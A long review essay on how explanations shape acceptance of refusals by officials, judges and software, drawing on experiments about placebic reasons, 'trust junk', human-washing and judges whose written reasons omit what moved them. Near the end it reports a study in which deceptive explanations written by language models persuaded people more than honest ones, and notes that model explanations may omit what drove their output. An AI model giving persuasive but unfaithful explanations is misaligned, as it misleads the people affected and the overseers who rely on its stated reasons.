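Workers at Plant A had better grounds for accepting the cut, since they had seen figures and could question the president about them. But the theft rate does not show whether those figures were right. Greenberg thought an explanation has to seem honest to work, so a president who presented invented charts convincingly might have prevented just as much theft until somebody checked them.

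### How much explanations help, and when they backfire

*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and how they responded to it. PLANSPONSOR's trade-press summary, *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, reports that employees were about 43 per cent less likely to retaliate after an adequate explanation. That figure covers anger, blame and complaints as well as theft, so it does not mean that theft fell by 43 per cent.

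Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that field researchers usually ask employees whether somebody explained the event adequately, and then compare the answers with the employees' other ratings. An employee who already trusts her manager will probably be generous in both, so some of the measured effect may come from existing goodwill. The laboratory experiments don't have this problem, because researchers decide who gets which explanation.

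Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones, which supports the legal practice of requiring reasons especially for refusals. They also helped more as excuses than as justifications. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right or the harm less serious than it looks. For example, "The fund ran out on 9 May" is an excuse, while "We keep the limit at $40,000 so that the money reaches the poorest households" is a justification. Shaw explained the difference by arguing that people given a good excuse can't imagine a better course of action, whereas people given a justification can disagree with the values behind it.

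This finding suggests that what gets a decision accepted can differ from what makes it legitimate. The Canadian judges in *Vavilov* required officials to justify their use of power to the people subject to it, but a justification seems to placate people less than an excuse does. An office that wanted only to keep applicants quiet would learn to say it had no choice, even where the officer had discretion. Excuses don't always work better, though. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of complaint letters in which customers reacted better to companies that accepted responsibility than to companies that denied it.

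A poor explanation can be worse than none. In *When Social Accounts Backfire*, Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004) gave some participants an unfair outcome along with a polite message or an apology. These participants punished the other party more than those who received no account, because they suspected manipulation. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that neither message had any substantive content, which makes both close to placebic reasons. They also describe an experiment in which Black respondents read about the mistreatment of a Black victim, and an excuse failed to reduce their sense of injustice. The researchers attributed this partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice. An institution may find it hardest to placate people who have good reason to distrust it.

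### Irrelevant facts about a discriminatory model

People examine a reason closely only if they have both the motive and the ability. Bobocel and Zdaniuk discuss a theory that people who lack either one rely on cues such as the number of arguments or the speaker's expertise. The photocopier experiment varied motive. When software makes the decision, people may lack the ability, because they can care a great deal about the decision and still not know what a good explanation of it would contain.

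Researchers began testing placebic, or empty, explanations of software in 2019. In a small laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted an app's nutrition advice about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. However, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that people underestimated the accuracy of image-classifying software when its explanations made little sense to them.

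Nourani later helped test a subtler kind of bad explanation, made up entirely of true statements. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for predicting that everybody would pass.

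Participants recruited online each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates, with their real exam results. Material like this, which raises confidence without helping anyone assess the model, is called "trust junk". It could easily suggest that the model used grades and class rank, though only race and gender affected its predictions.

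The group that saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. Of that group's wrong predictions, 89.3 per cent followed the model, compared with 75.3 per cent for the others. Its members also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. Participants with the least information rated the model's fairness with respect to race at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while both of the other groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender in their written comments, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

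The extra material was performative rather than placebic, because it contained plenty of information but the prediction did not use it. A candidate who used it to contest the result would argue about his grades, even though different grades would not have changed the outcome.

Each group had fewer than thirty people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Correll and colleagues showed no group a faithful explanation, so they could not measure how much one would have lowered trust. Their participants had nothing at stake, and a rejected candidate would probably read more carefully. But each participant saw eight predictions and could look for a pattern, whereas a candidate normally sees only his own.

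## Refusal letters from officials and from machines

Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024) compared refusal letters that gave an empty reason, no reason or informative reasons, and also varied whether an official or a machine had made the decision. The letters concerned matters such as a daycare place, which matters more to most people than a turn at a photocopier. The study first appeared as a discussion paper, and Erasmus University Rotterdam lists a version published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2026.

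### Three refusals and five kinds of letter

Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender and education that matched the population aged 18 to 69. Everyone read three short stories in random order, each ending with a refusal letter.

In one story, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan who has to live in a reception centre in Cologne asks to move to one in Hamburg, where his sister lives. In another, a mother who mostly works from home applies for a place for her three-year-old at three nearby bilingual daycare centres. In the third, a graduate in business psychology applies for a master's course in psychology at the University of Düsseldorf.

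Participants received one of five kinds of letter, and the same kind in all three stories. The daycare letters show how they differed.

| Kind of letter | What the office told the mother besides the refusal |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing |
| Placebic | It allocates places under "the applicable regulations" |
| Abstract rule | It allocates places according to the capacity of the centres parents choose, so that children get care near home from the date they need it |
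| Counterfactual | The same rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered bilingual centres further away |
| Causal | The same rule, and that the centres she named have no free places |

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A causal explanation gives the facts that led to the decision. Henning and Langenbach call both individualised because they deal with the mother's own case, while the other letters would fit any refusal.

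The ten groups had 408 to 436 people each. In five of them, the letter ended "Yours sincerely, Meyer". In the other five, it had no signature, and a notice explained that a machine had made the decision without human involvement.

After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authorities had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings into one fairness score. Participants hardly distinguished between the two questions (the correlation was 0.88), so a better letter made the refusal itself seem fairer, even though the mother still had no daycare place.

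### How much each reason added

The table shows how much each kind of letter raised the fairness score compared with a letter that gave no reason, after adjusting for the story and for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood. The last column shows how much higher people rated the official than the machine when both sent the same kind of letter.

| Kind of letter | Added to the official's score | Added to the machine's score | Official's lead over the machine |
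|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | – | – | about 0.6 |
| Placebic | 0.39 | 0.30 | about 0.7 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | about 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | about 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | about 0.2 |

The empty reason had nearly half the effect of the causal one when it came from an official, but only a quarter when it came from a machine. Participants also rated a machine that stated its rule slightly higher than one that cited "the applicable regulations", but rated officials the same in both cases. Perhaps they assumed that Meyer had read the file and had reasons that the letter left out. The notice about automation would have removed that assumption.

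When letters gave no reason, the average score was 3.2 for officials and 2.7 for machines. Even the best letters raised it only to about 4, the middle of the scale. Individualised reasons moved people from thinking a refusal somewhat unfair to being roughly undecided.

Langer and colleagues argued from their photocopier study that empty reasons stop working when the stakes rise. The German result doesn't really contradict this, because the stakes were high only for the characters in the stories. The participants lost nothing and had little reason to read closely. And in the asylum story, the official's letter with an empty reason did not score significantly better than giving no reason.

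Henning and Langenbach write that public agencies "can already profit in terms of perceived fairness" from very reduced, easily automated reasons, but they add that reasons must also be legally valid and practically useful. An office that cared only about its fairness ratings could still get much of the benefit by pasting one sentence into every refusal. The mother could check the causal letter by phoning the three centres, but she could do nothing with the pasted sentence.

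Across the three stories combined, the letters that gave applicants the most usable information scored highest, which is some evidence that people accept decisions for good reasons. But the causal letter did best in the daycare story, where it was also an excuse, which Shaw, Wild and Colquitt had found more effective than a justification. The counterfactual letter scored significantly lower there, possibly because it seemed to blame the mother for her choice of centres.

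Another weakness of counterfactual explanations is that several changes would often have reversed a refusal, so somebody must choose which one to mention. If a bilingual centre across town and a German-only centre next door both had room, the office could truthfully mention either. Henning and Langenbach also note that a truthful counterfactual may reveal an illegal criterion. If an office's system would have accepted the same application from a man, the office has a motive to mention a different change.

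German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from the normal duty to give reasons. Based on these results, the exemption lets authorities omit reasons where giving them would most improve perceived fairness.

### A precise reason that did no better than an empty one

The university story does not fit the general pattern. When an official refused the student, neither individualised letter scored higher than the placebic one, and the letter that stated only the rule scored significantly lower. When a machine refused her, the individualised letters scored higher than the others.

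Henning and Langenbach suggest that participants may have had too much to read, because the university's rule was much longer than the rules in the other stories. They could not test this because the stories also differed in other ways.

The content of the letters is another possible explanation. The rule set an admission limit of 2.10 for the final grade, and the student had 1.90, which is better on the German scale. Anyone who saw only the rule could reasonably think that she had qualified. The individualised letters stated that she had earned only eight of the required ten credit points in physiological and biological psychology. She could check this exact reason against her transcript, but participants may also have found it petty, especially from a human official who might have used some discretion. They may not have expected that discretion from a machine.

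Whichever explanation is right, the placebic letter had the advantage of leaving out the detail that might have made people object. No university should want that advantage, because the student needs the detail. She might be able to show that another module covered the missing material, or take an extra course and apply again. A university that chose its letters by their fairness ratings would have no reason to give her this information.

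### The fairness gap between people and machines

Other researchers had already found that people rate an automated decision as less fair than the same decision by a person. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in the United States that described a man's case, and the decision always went against him. In the first, with 1,710 people, an arbitrator denied him a refund on a $2,500 camera, or a judge refused him bail or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. In half of the versions an algorithm decided instead. The descriptions presented the human and the algorithm as highly competent, but people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

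Chen and colleagues also varied whether John got a hearing. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points on average, with no clear difference between judge and algorithm.

The study also varied whether the decision was "interpretable", meaning that participants read that the decider had used a flowchart, so John or anyone else could work out how much each factor had counted. Participants did not see the flowchart, and "interpretable" did not mean that anyone had given John a reason. Being told that somebody could understand the decision was enough to make it seem fairer, raising ratings by 0.30 points.

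*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports a similar effect among consumers. People who believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it, even when they never read the explanation. They could then rely on its results without good reason. A link marked "How we decided" might therefore reassure applicants who never click it, whatever the page contains.

In the bail experiment, a hearing and interpretability together raised perceived fairness by roughly the gap between judges and algorithms. People saw an algorithm that offered both as about as fair as a judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A judge who also offered both would again seem fairer, because the improvements helped judges just as much. In the German experiment, individualised reasons helped machines more than officials, so the gap narrowed even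 when both gave them. The results may differ because German participants read an actual reason and American participants read only a description of the process, though the decisions and countries differed too.

The American participants seem to have preferred human judges mainly because they thought them more accurate and thorough. Their sense of whether John had a voice, or whether the judge understood his position, explained less of the preference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that individualised reasons may improve people's view of machine decisions by giving them evidence that the machine used the right facts, an impression that a fabricated reason could also create.

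Human involvement can reassure people even when the human does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed entirely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

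A procedure, like a reason, can be only for show. An office could have an official sign a machine's refusals and get the higher fairness rating that people give to officials, even though the official would have approved whatever the machine produced.

The fairness gap does not appear everywhere. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) found that perceptions of how universities allocate topics to students depended on whether the outcome was favourable, not on whether an AI or a person had made the choice. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier studies of traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement in which people preferred automated decisions under some conditions. In their own data, individualised reasons left no statistically detectable gap in the asylum and university stories, but a gap of about 0.3 points remained in the daycare story.

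### When openness helps, and when it doesn't

An authority can publish its algorithm, explain its decisions, or do both. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared how access and explanation affect trust in two experiments. One concerned a refused visa, where the official had little discretion, and the other a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official had a lot. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects were not consistent across the two settings.

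*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the work in China. Explanations again raised trust, and more so where officials had greater discretion. Unlike in the original, access to the algorithm also mattered. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The finding about discretion is worrying if it holds more widely, because an official's stated reason is hardest to compare with her actual reason when she can choose freely between outcomes.

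Some of an explanation's effect may have little to do with its content. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens (*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, 2025). They showed 717 people an explanation of the procedure, of the rationale, of both, or of neither. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. After another experiment with 1,005 people, they suggested that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain, "regardless of the nature of this explanation".

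Effort can't be all that matters, because the German participants usually preferred specific letters to empty ones. Still, if people read an explanation partly as a sign of effort, software makes that sign less reliable. A personal paragraph from an official used to show that somebody had spent time on the case, but a language model can write thousands of them at almost no cost. The model's explanation may also leave out what influenced the decision.

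Transparency can also make decisions seem less legitimate. In a 2011 article, "Do We Really Want to Know?", the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht reported that it could have this effect, based on an experiment about how authorities set priorities in health care. People who see how a committee chooses between patients learn that it turned some away, which they may have preferred not to think about.

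A later study by de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), used stories about decisions in schools. Transparency could raise acceptance, but so could a careful justification given after a closed meeting. Opening the meeting raised acceptance more than such a justification only when the members deliberated in a way close to the democratic ideal. An institution whose meetings don't meet that standard therefore has little incentive to open them, since a well-written statement will gain as much acceptance. Readers of that statement can't tell whether anybody in the meeting made the argument it contains.

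Research on AI is similarly divided. Yu and Li describe earlier studies in which transparency increased trust, others in which it made no difference, and others in which trust rose with moderate transparency and fell with more. Henning and Langenbach cite evidence that overly long or complicated explanations reduce trust. The university letter would be another example if it failed because of its length.

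These negative results make it hard to claim that giving reasons always raises confidence, but they don't weaken other arguments for giving reasons. When people trust a health authority less after seeing how it sets priorities, the information may have misled them, or they may have trusted the authority too much before.

### Fewer appeals

Fairness ratings do not measure what people would do about a refusal. A 2026 study by University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin came closer by asking about appeals. In the study, 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

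Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. Participants who got an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing on average.

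The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to respect. Participants who received an explanation felt the court had treated them with more respect, and this accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. That supports the old claim that giving reasons shows respect, at least as a claim about how people feel. The percentages are uncertain, because general goodwill towards the court could raise ratings of both respect and trust, as it could in the surveys of employees.

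When a judge rules with the help of AI, explaining the AI's recommendation leaves part of the decision unexplained, because the judge still has to accept or reject it. A litigant may learn exactly how the software reached its recommendation without learning why the judge followed it.

Courts and agencies have good reasons to want fewer appeals, which cost money, take months, and often fail. If Ruth's grants office tells her truthfully that her income is $3,000 above a limit it applies to everyone, the letter spares her a pointless appeal. But if the officer refused her over an old complaint and waives the limit for other people, the same letter may persuade her to drop an appeal she would have won. It would also hide the waivers from anyone who might have asked about them.

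A fall in appeals doesn't show whether an office's explanations help people recognize wrong refusals. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. The reviewer receives 500 appeals and sees 50 of the mistakes. If the office adds a soothing but uninformative paragraph to its letters, and appeals fall by a fifth in both groups, the reviewer receives 400 appeals and sees only 40 mistakes. If the office instead gives its real reasons, people can judge their own chances. Perhaps 200 of the 900 people it rightly refused still appeal, along with 80 of the 100 it wrongly refused. The reviewer then receives only 280 appeals but sees 80 mistakes.

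It therefore matters who stops appealing. An experiment could test this by giving some of the imagined rulings errors that a faithful explanation would reveal. Good explanations should make people more likely to appeal against those rulings. The same applies when the true reason is a bad one. If an officer honestly wrote that she had refused Ruth because of the complaint, she should expect an appeal, and it would be a sign that the letter had worked.

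*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of letting people contest decisions. It can correct errors, and it respects their dignity as reasoning individuals or as members of the community. A false explanation that dissuades someone from appealing deprives them of both benefits, although they may feel more respected than if they had received no explanation.

### What happens when people learn the truth

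All these participants judged decisions that affected someone else or that they only imagined affecting them. People who lose something may read more closely, or may be too angry for any explanation to help. Intending to appeal also differs from appealing, and in Greenberg's factories the workers' ratings imperfectly predicted the thefts.

More importantly for faithfulness, neither the German nor the Dublin researchers compared true reasons with false ones. The stories gave German participants no information about what happened inside the office, so they could not have detected a pretext and would have given a false letter with the same wording the same score. If Henning and Langenbach had told half of them that the daycare centres had free places, the causal letter would presumably have lost its advantage.

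*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people judge news, collected 11,780 judgements from 589 people and found that deceptive explanations written by AI systems persuaded them more than accurate and honest ones. Someone who invents an explanation can choose whatever sounds most convincing because it doesn't have to fit the facts. People judging news reports can draw on what they know about the world, but a refused applicant usually knows much less about the office that refused her.

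Experiments on broken promises suggest how discovering a deception affects trust. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play repeated rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered when the partner behaved badly and then behaved well for several rounds, but it never recovered fully if the partner had also deceived them, even after an apology and further good behaviour. If official reasons work similarly, an office that gives a false reason risks a more lasting loss of trust than one that refuses without giving any. But players find out within a few rounds, because the promised money doesn't arrive. Ruth may never find out why the officer refused her, so the office might keep her trust indefinitely.

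A false promise also differs from a reason written after the decision. An applicant might forgive an officer who started from a hunch and then checked it honestly against the rules, but not one who copied a paragraph from a template. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same refusal letter and later telling one group that the stated reason was the real one, another that the officer had added it after a genuine check, and a third that nobody had compared it with the file. Henning and Langenbach's daycare letters would suit this experiment well, with an added question about whether the mother should appeal.

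## Federal judges whose written reasons left out what moved them

An applicant can't tell from a refusal letter how the decision was actually made. Researchers can learn more by giving many people the same case, changing one feature at random, and comparing the decisions with the written reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* with 32 US federal judges, who regularly write reasons as part of their job.

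### Two generals and two precedents

The judges, attending a seminar at Harvard Law School, had 50 minutes to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes. As his country's most senior officer, he had supplied ammunition, fuel and personnel to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. Both sides accepted that he had not directed this help specifically at the crimes, and disagreed only about whether the law required this for a conviction. The case materials are in the article's *Online Appendix*.

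Some judges received the case of Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others received the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The two men had given essentially the same help with the same knowledge. Judges can properly consider remorse when sentencing, but not when deciding whether someone committed the crime.

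Each judge also saw one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal. In *Šainović*, the tribunal rejected the requirement of specific direction, which supported conviction. In *Vasiljević*, it included the requirement in a definition, which supported acquittal. Neither decision settled the question, because lawyers could argue that the facts of *Šainović* were different and that the tribunal had mentioned the requirement only in passing in *Vasiljević*.

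The table counts the judges who upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supporting conviction | Precedent supporting acquittal | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Horvat | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Both defendants | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The gap between the defendants was about 45 percentage points, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the one the precedent supported. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, which was closer to how law students behaved. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn report that 91 students from elite American schools responded to the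 precedent and not to the defendant.

Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since they gave reasons for the opposite result. With those entries corrected, the judges upheld 14 of 15 convictions for Vuković and 9 of 17 for Horvat, a gap of 40 percentage points.

Three other judges gave no usable reasons. Of the remaining 29, 20 discussed the precedent, and the rest wrote mainly about the statute and the evidence. Spamann and Klöhn report that the reasons did not mention the defendant's characteristics. This is right except for one judge, who referred to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over" but still upheld Horvat's conviction.

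The judges treated the precedents differently in the two cases. In Vuković's case, all five judges who discussed the precedent for conviction followed it, and one called its test "persuasive and authoritative". Five of the six who discussed the precedent for acquittal set it aside, mostly because it had not really been about aiding and abetting. In Horvat's case, three of the six who discussed the precedent for conviction declined to follow it, and one of them thought the question was still "an open one". Each position is defensible, so someone reading only one opinion would have no reason to suspect that the defendant's character had mattered.

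The experiment shows an effect across the group but can't identify which judges produced it. Some would have upheld either man's conviction, and their written reasons may have been their real ones. The two defendants also differed in nationality, politics and remorse, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. With only 32 judges, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points.

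Later experiments found much less evidence that sympathy affects judges' decisions. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the same case to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American participants. The gap between the defendants was nine points, and chance could produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered. The original experiment therefore supports only the claim that experienced judges can write competent legal reasons that leave out a factor with a large effect on their decisions, not that federal judges usually decide by sympathy.

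By contrast, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) found in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* that precedent influenced Chinese judges who did not cite it in their reasons. Both they and the federal judges may have been writing what their legal systems expect an opinion to contain.

### Why people misreport their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

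According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices by consulting a theory of what normally causes such choices. Quality, unlike position, is a plausible reason for choosing stockings. An outsider with the same theory would give the same answer, and in their studies observers' guesses often matched participants' reports. The law professors' forecast fits this pattern, since they expected precedent to matter most and the judges wrote about precedent.

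Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have compared the stockings one by one, preferring each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected their choice through a comparison they could report accurately. Something similar may have happened to the judges. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched a lecturer with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance more irritating, and did not realise that this was because they disliked him.

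Dislike of Vuković could also have made the case against him look stronger. One judge who upheld his conviction described the military campaign as "an illegal enterprise from the outset", while one who overturned Horvat's conviction on nearly identical facts described an army "engaged in legitimate military operations". If those judges really decided on those grounds, their stated reasons were accurate but incomplete. The defendant's character would also have been part of the basis for each decision, because the same facts would have looked different with a different defendant.

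A Swedish experiment shows that people can easily explain a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent including those they reported later. Many justified their supposed choice by describing the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. The explanations for swapped photographs were about as specific and confident as those for real choices, so neither quality showed whether an explanation was faithful.

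The experiment, in which people chose between two strangers' faces, makes it less surprising that a judge could explain a decision fluently without knowing everything that produced it. But choosing a face takes seconds and commits nobody to anything, and a judge who has spent 50 minutes on an appeal would surely notice if someone reversed her decision.

### Concealment and honest mistakes

A judge conceals her reasons if she knows that she upheld the conviction because she despised Vuković, but writes about precedent instead. Another judge might uphold it out of the same contempt but believe that precedent decided the matter, which is an honest mistake. In Schwartzman's terms the second judge is sincere, though her rationale is no more faithful than the first judge's.

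The judges had little to gain from concealment, because Spamann had promised not to record their names, but they may have kept to professional habits anyway. Spamann and colleagues think judicial opinions are weak evidence of how judges think, partly because judges must project a certain image to maintain their legitimacy. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, observe that judges rarely disclose an influence they know to be improper. In their experiments, Chinese judges used various legal techniques to rationalise biased decisions. A judge can use such techniques to deceive others or, without realising it, to persuade herself.

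To test whether judges are concealing the influence of a defendant's likeability or are honestly mistaken about it, one could ask them in private how often their colleagues would decide differently if the defendant were more likeable, and reward accurate answers. Judges who are concealing the influence should be able to estimate it fairly well, while those who are honestly mistaken should say that it hardly exists.

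A duty of sincerity, backed by penalties, can deter an official from hiding a reason she knows, and American courts have a separate body of law on deliberate pretexts. The duty doesn't help when she believes the reasons she writes, so her office would have to look across many files for what influenced her.

### Writing the reasons first

Evidence from China suggests that making judges write reasons before deciding can reduce bias, even if people can't reliably report why they decided. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran three experiments with serving Chinese judges. The first tested whether writing reasons changed the effect of information designed to make judges dislike a defendant. Some judges had to write their reasons before deciding, while others went straight to the decision. The information had a significantly smaller effect on the judges who wrote first.

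Writing reasons reduced the influence of an improper factor, so at least some judges must have decided differently because they had to write them. This is the strongest support for the claim that giving reasons constrains the decision-maker. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result and couldn't.

In Liu's second experiment, a compulsory period of deliberation reduced bias by a similar amount, so the benefit may have come from slowing down rather than from writing. If so, an office could get the same benefit by making officers wait before they refuse anyone. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that people expect written reasons to make judges follow the law more strictly, both because writing makes judges think and because others can hold them to what they wrote. Liu's comparison with a pause is relevant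 only to the first explanation.

The American judges had most of an hour and knew they would have to give reasons, yet the defendant's character seems to have had a large effect on them. Perhaps it matters that nobody made them write before deciding. The instructions asked for a decision and a brief summary of the reasoning, so a judge could easily have made up her mind while reading and written the summary afterwards. The cases and legal systems were too different for the comparison to prove this. Still, if Ruth's grants office wanted its letters to improve its decisions, it would do better to have officers draft the reasons before they decide whether to pay.

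In the third experiment, Liu had judges delegate the writing of their reasons, much as judges delegate opinions to law clerks, and this reinforced their biases. A clerk whose job is to defend a result has little occasion to tell the judge that it can't be justified in writing, and the judge never has to find out for herself. Delegated reasons can therefore look like a safeguard even though the judge has skipped the writing that might have exposed a weak decision.

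### The double-standard argument

If human reasons are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, makes this argument. When a judge explains a decision, we accept the considerations that support it and don't ask what happened in her brain. The paper argues that automated systems should give the same kind of explanation, and that demanding a full account of their inner workings holds them to a standard no human could meet.

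Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, reach a similar conclusion from administrative law. Their example is a Danish parent who asks a municipality to replace earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, it has to explain how the child's condition compares with the legal test for a serious illness. Olsen and colleagues call this a legal explanation rather than a causal one. They think the existing duty to explain protects citizens well enough, whether a person or an algorithm prepares the decision. They support research into more transparent algorithms but oppose making transparency a condition of using them.

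They are right that a diagram of the software would be of little use to the parent. They also argue that a stricter standard for machines would be invalid because it would differ from current law, but legislators can change the law if machines create new dangers.

Their proposed safeguard, an "administrative Turing test", shows how a purely legal explanation can miss bias. An office would compare drafts by people and by software, and use the software only if a caseworker couldn't immediately tell them apart. This tests how a draft reads, and the reasons in Vuković's case read like ordinary judicial reasons, so software that reproduced both the reasons and the bias would pass.

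Spamann and Klöhn's result only partly supports the double-standard argument. It shows that people fall short of the ideal against which critics measure machines. But it also shows that the standard now applied to people misses a serious fault, which is a reason not to extend it to machines. Demanding more of both people and machines would also treat them equally.

Defenders of a higher standard for machines reply that a human decision-maker can be questioned. Questioning can reveal that an official overlooked a document or misread a rule, but it is less effective at revealing hidden influences, because the official may sincerely deny them, as the shoppers did. Litigants also can't normally cross-examine a judge about how she reached her decision. A language model will answer any number of questions, but its answers may also omit what influenced its output.

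Experiments give little support to the reply that precedent binds human judges. In the seven-country experiment, judges upheld the conviction only six percentage points more often when the precedent strongly favoured conviction than when it strongly favoured acquittal, a difference that chance could easily produce. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review the few direct experiments and call the effect of law "puzzlingly weak". By contrast, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and precedent strongly affected its decisions while sympathy did not.

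These experiments used cases where lawyers could reasonably disagree, or where no higher court could reverse the judge. Spamann and colleagues point out that American courts have consistently followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. A clear precedent does constrain judges when a higher court can enforce it. A judge who departs from such a precedent also has to say so and defend the decision, whereas a software update can change how an office decides without anyone noticing.

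Responsibility is a better ground for treating people and machines differently. Ruth's officer can apologise, be disciplined, or have to defend the refusal before a tribunal. Software can't meaningfully do any of this, so the office has to answer for it. But the office can't answer properly for a refusal if none of its staff knows what produced it. Keeping humans responsible therefore gives the office a reason to investigate its software more thoroughly than its staff.

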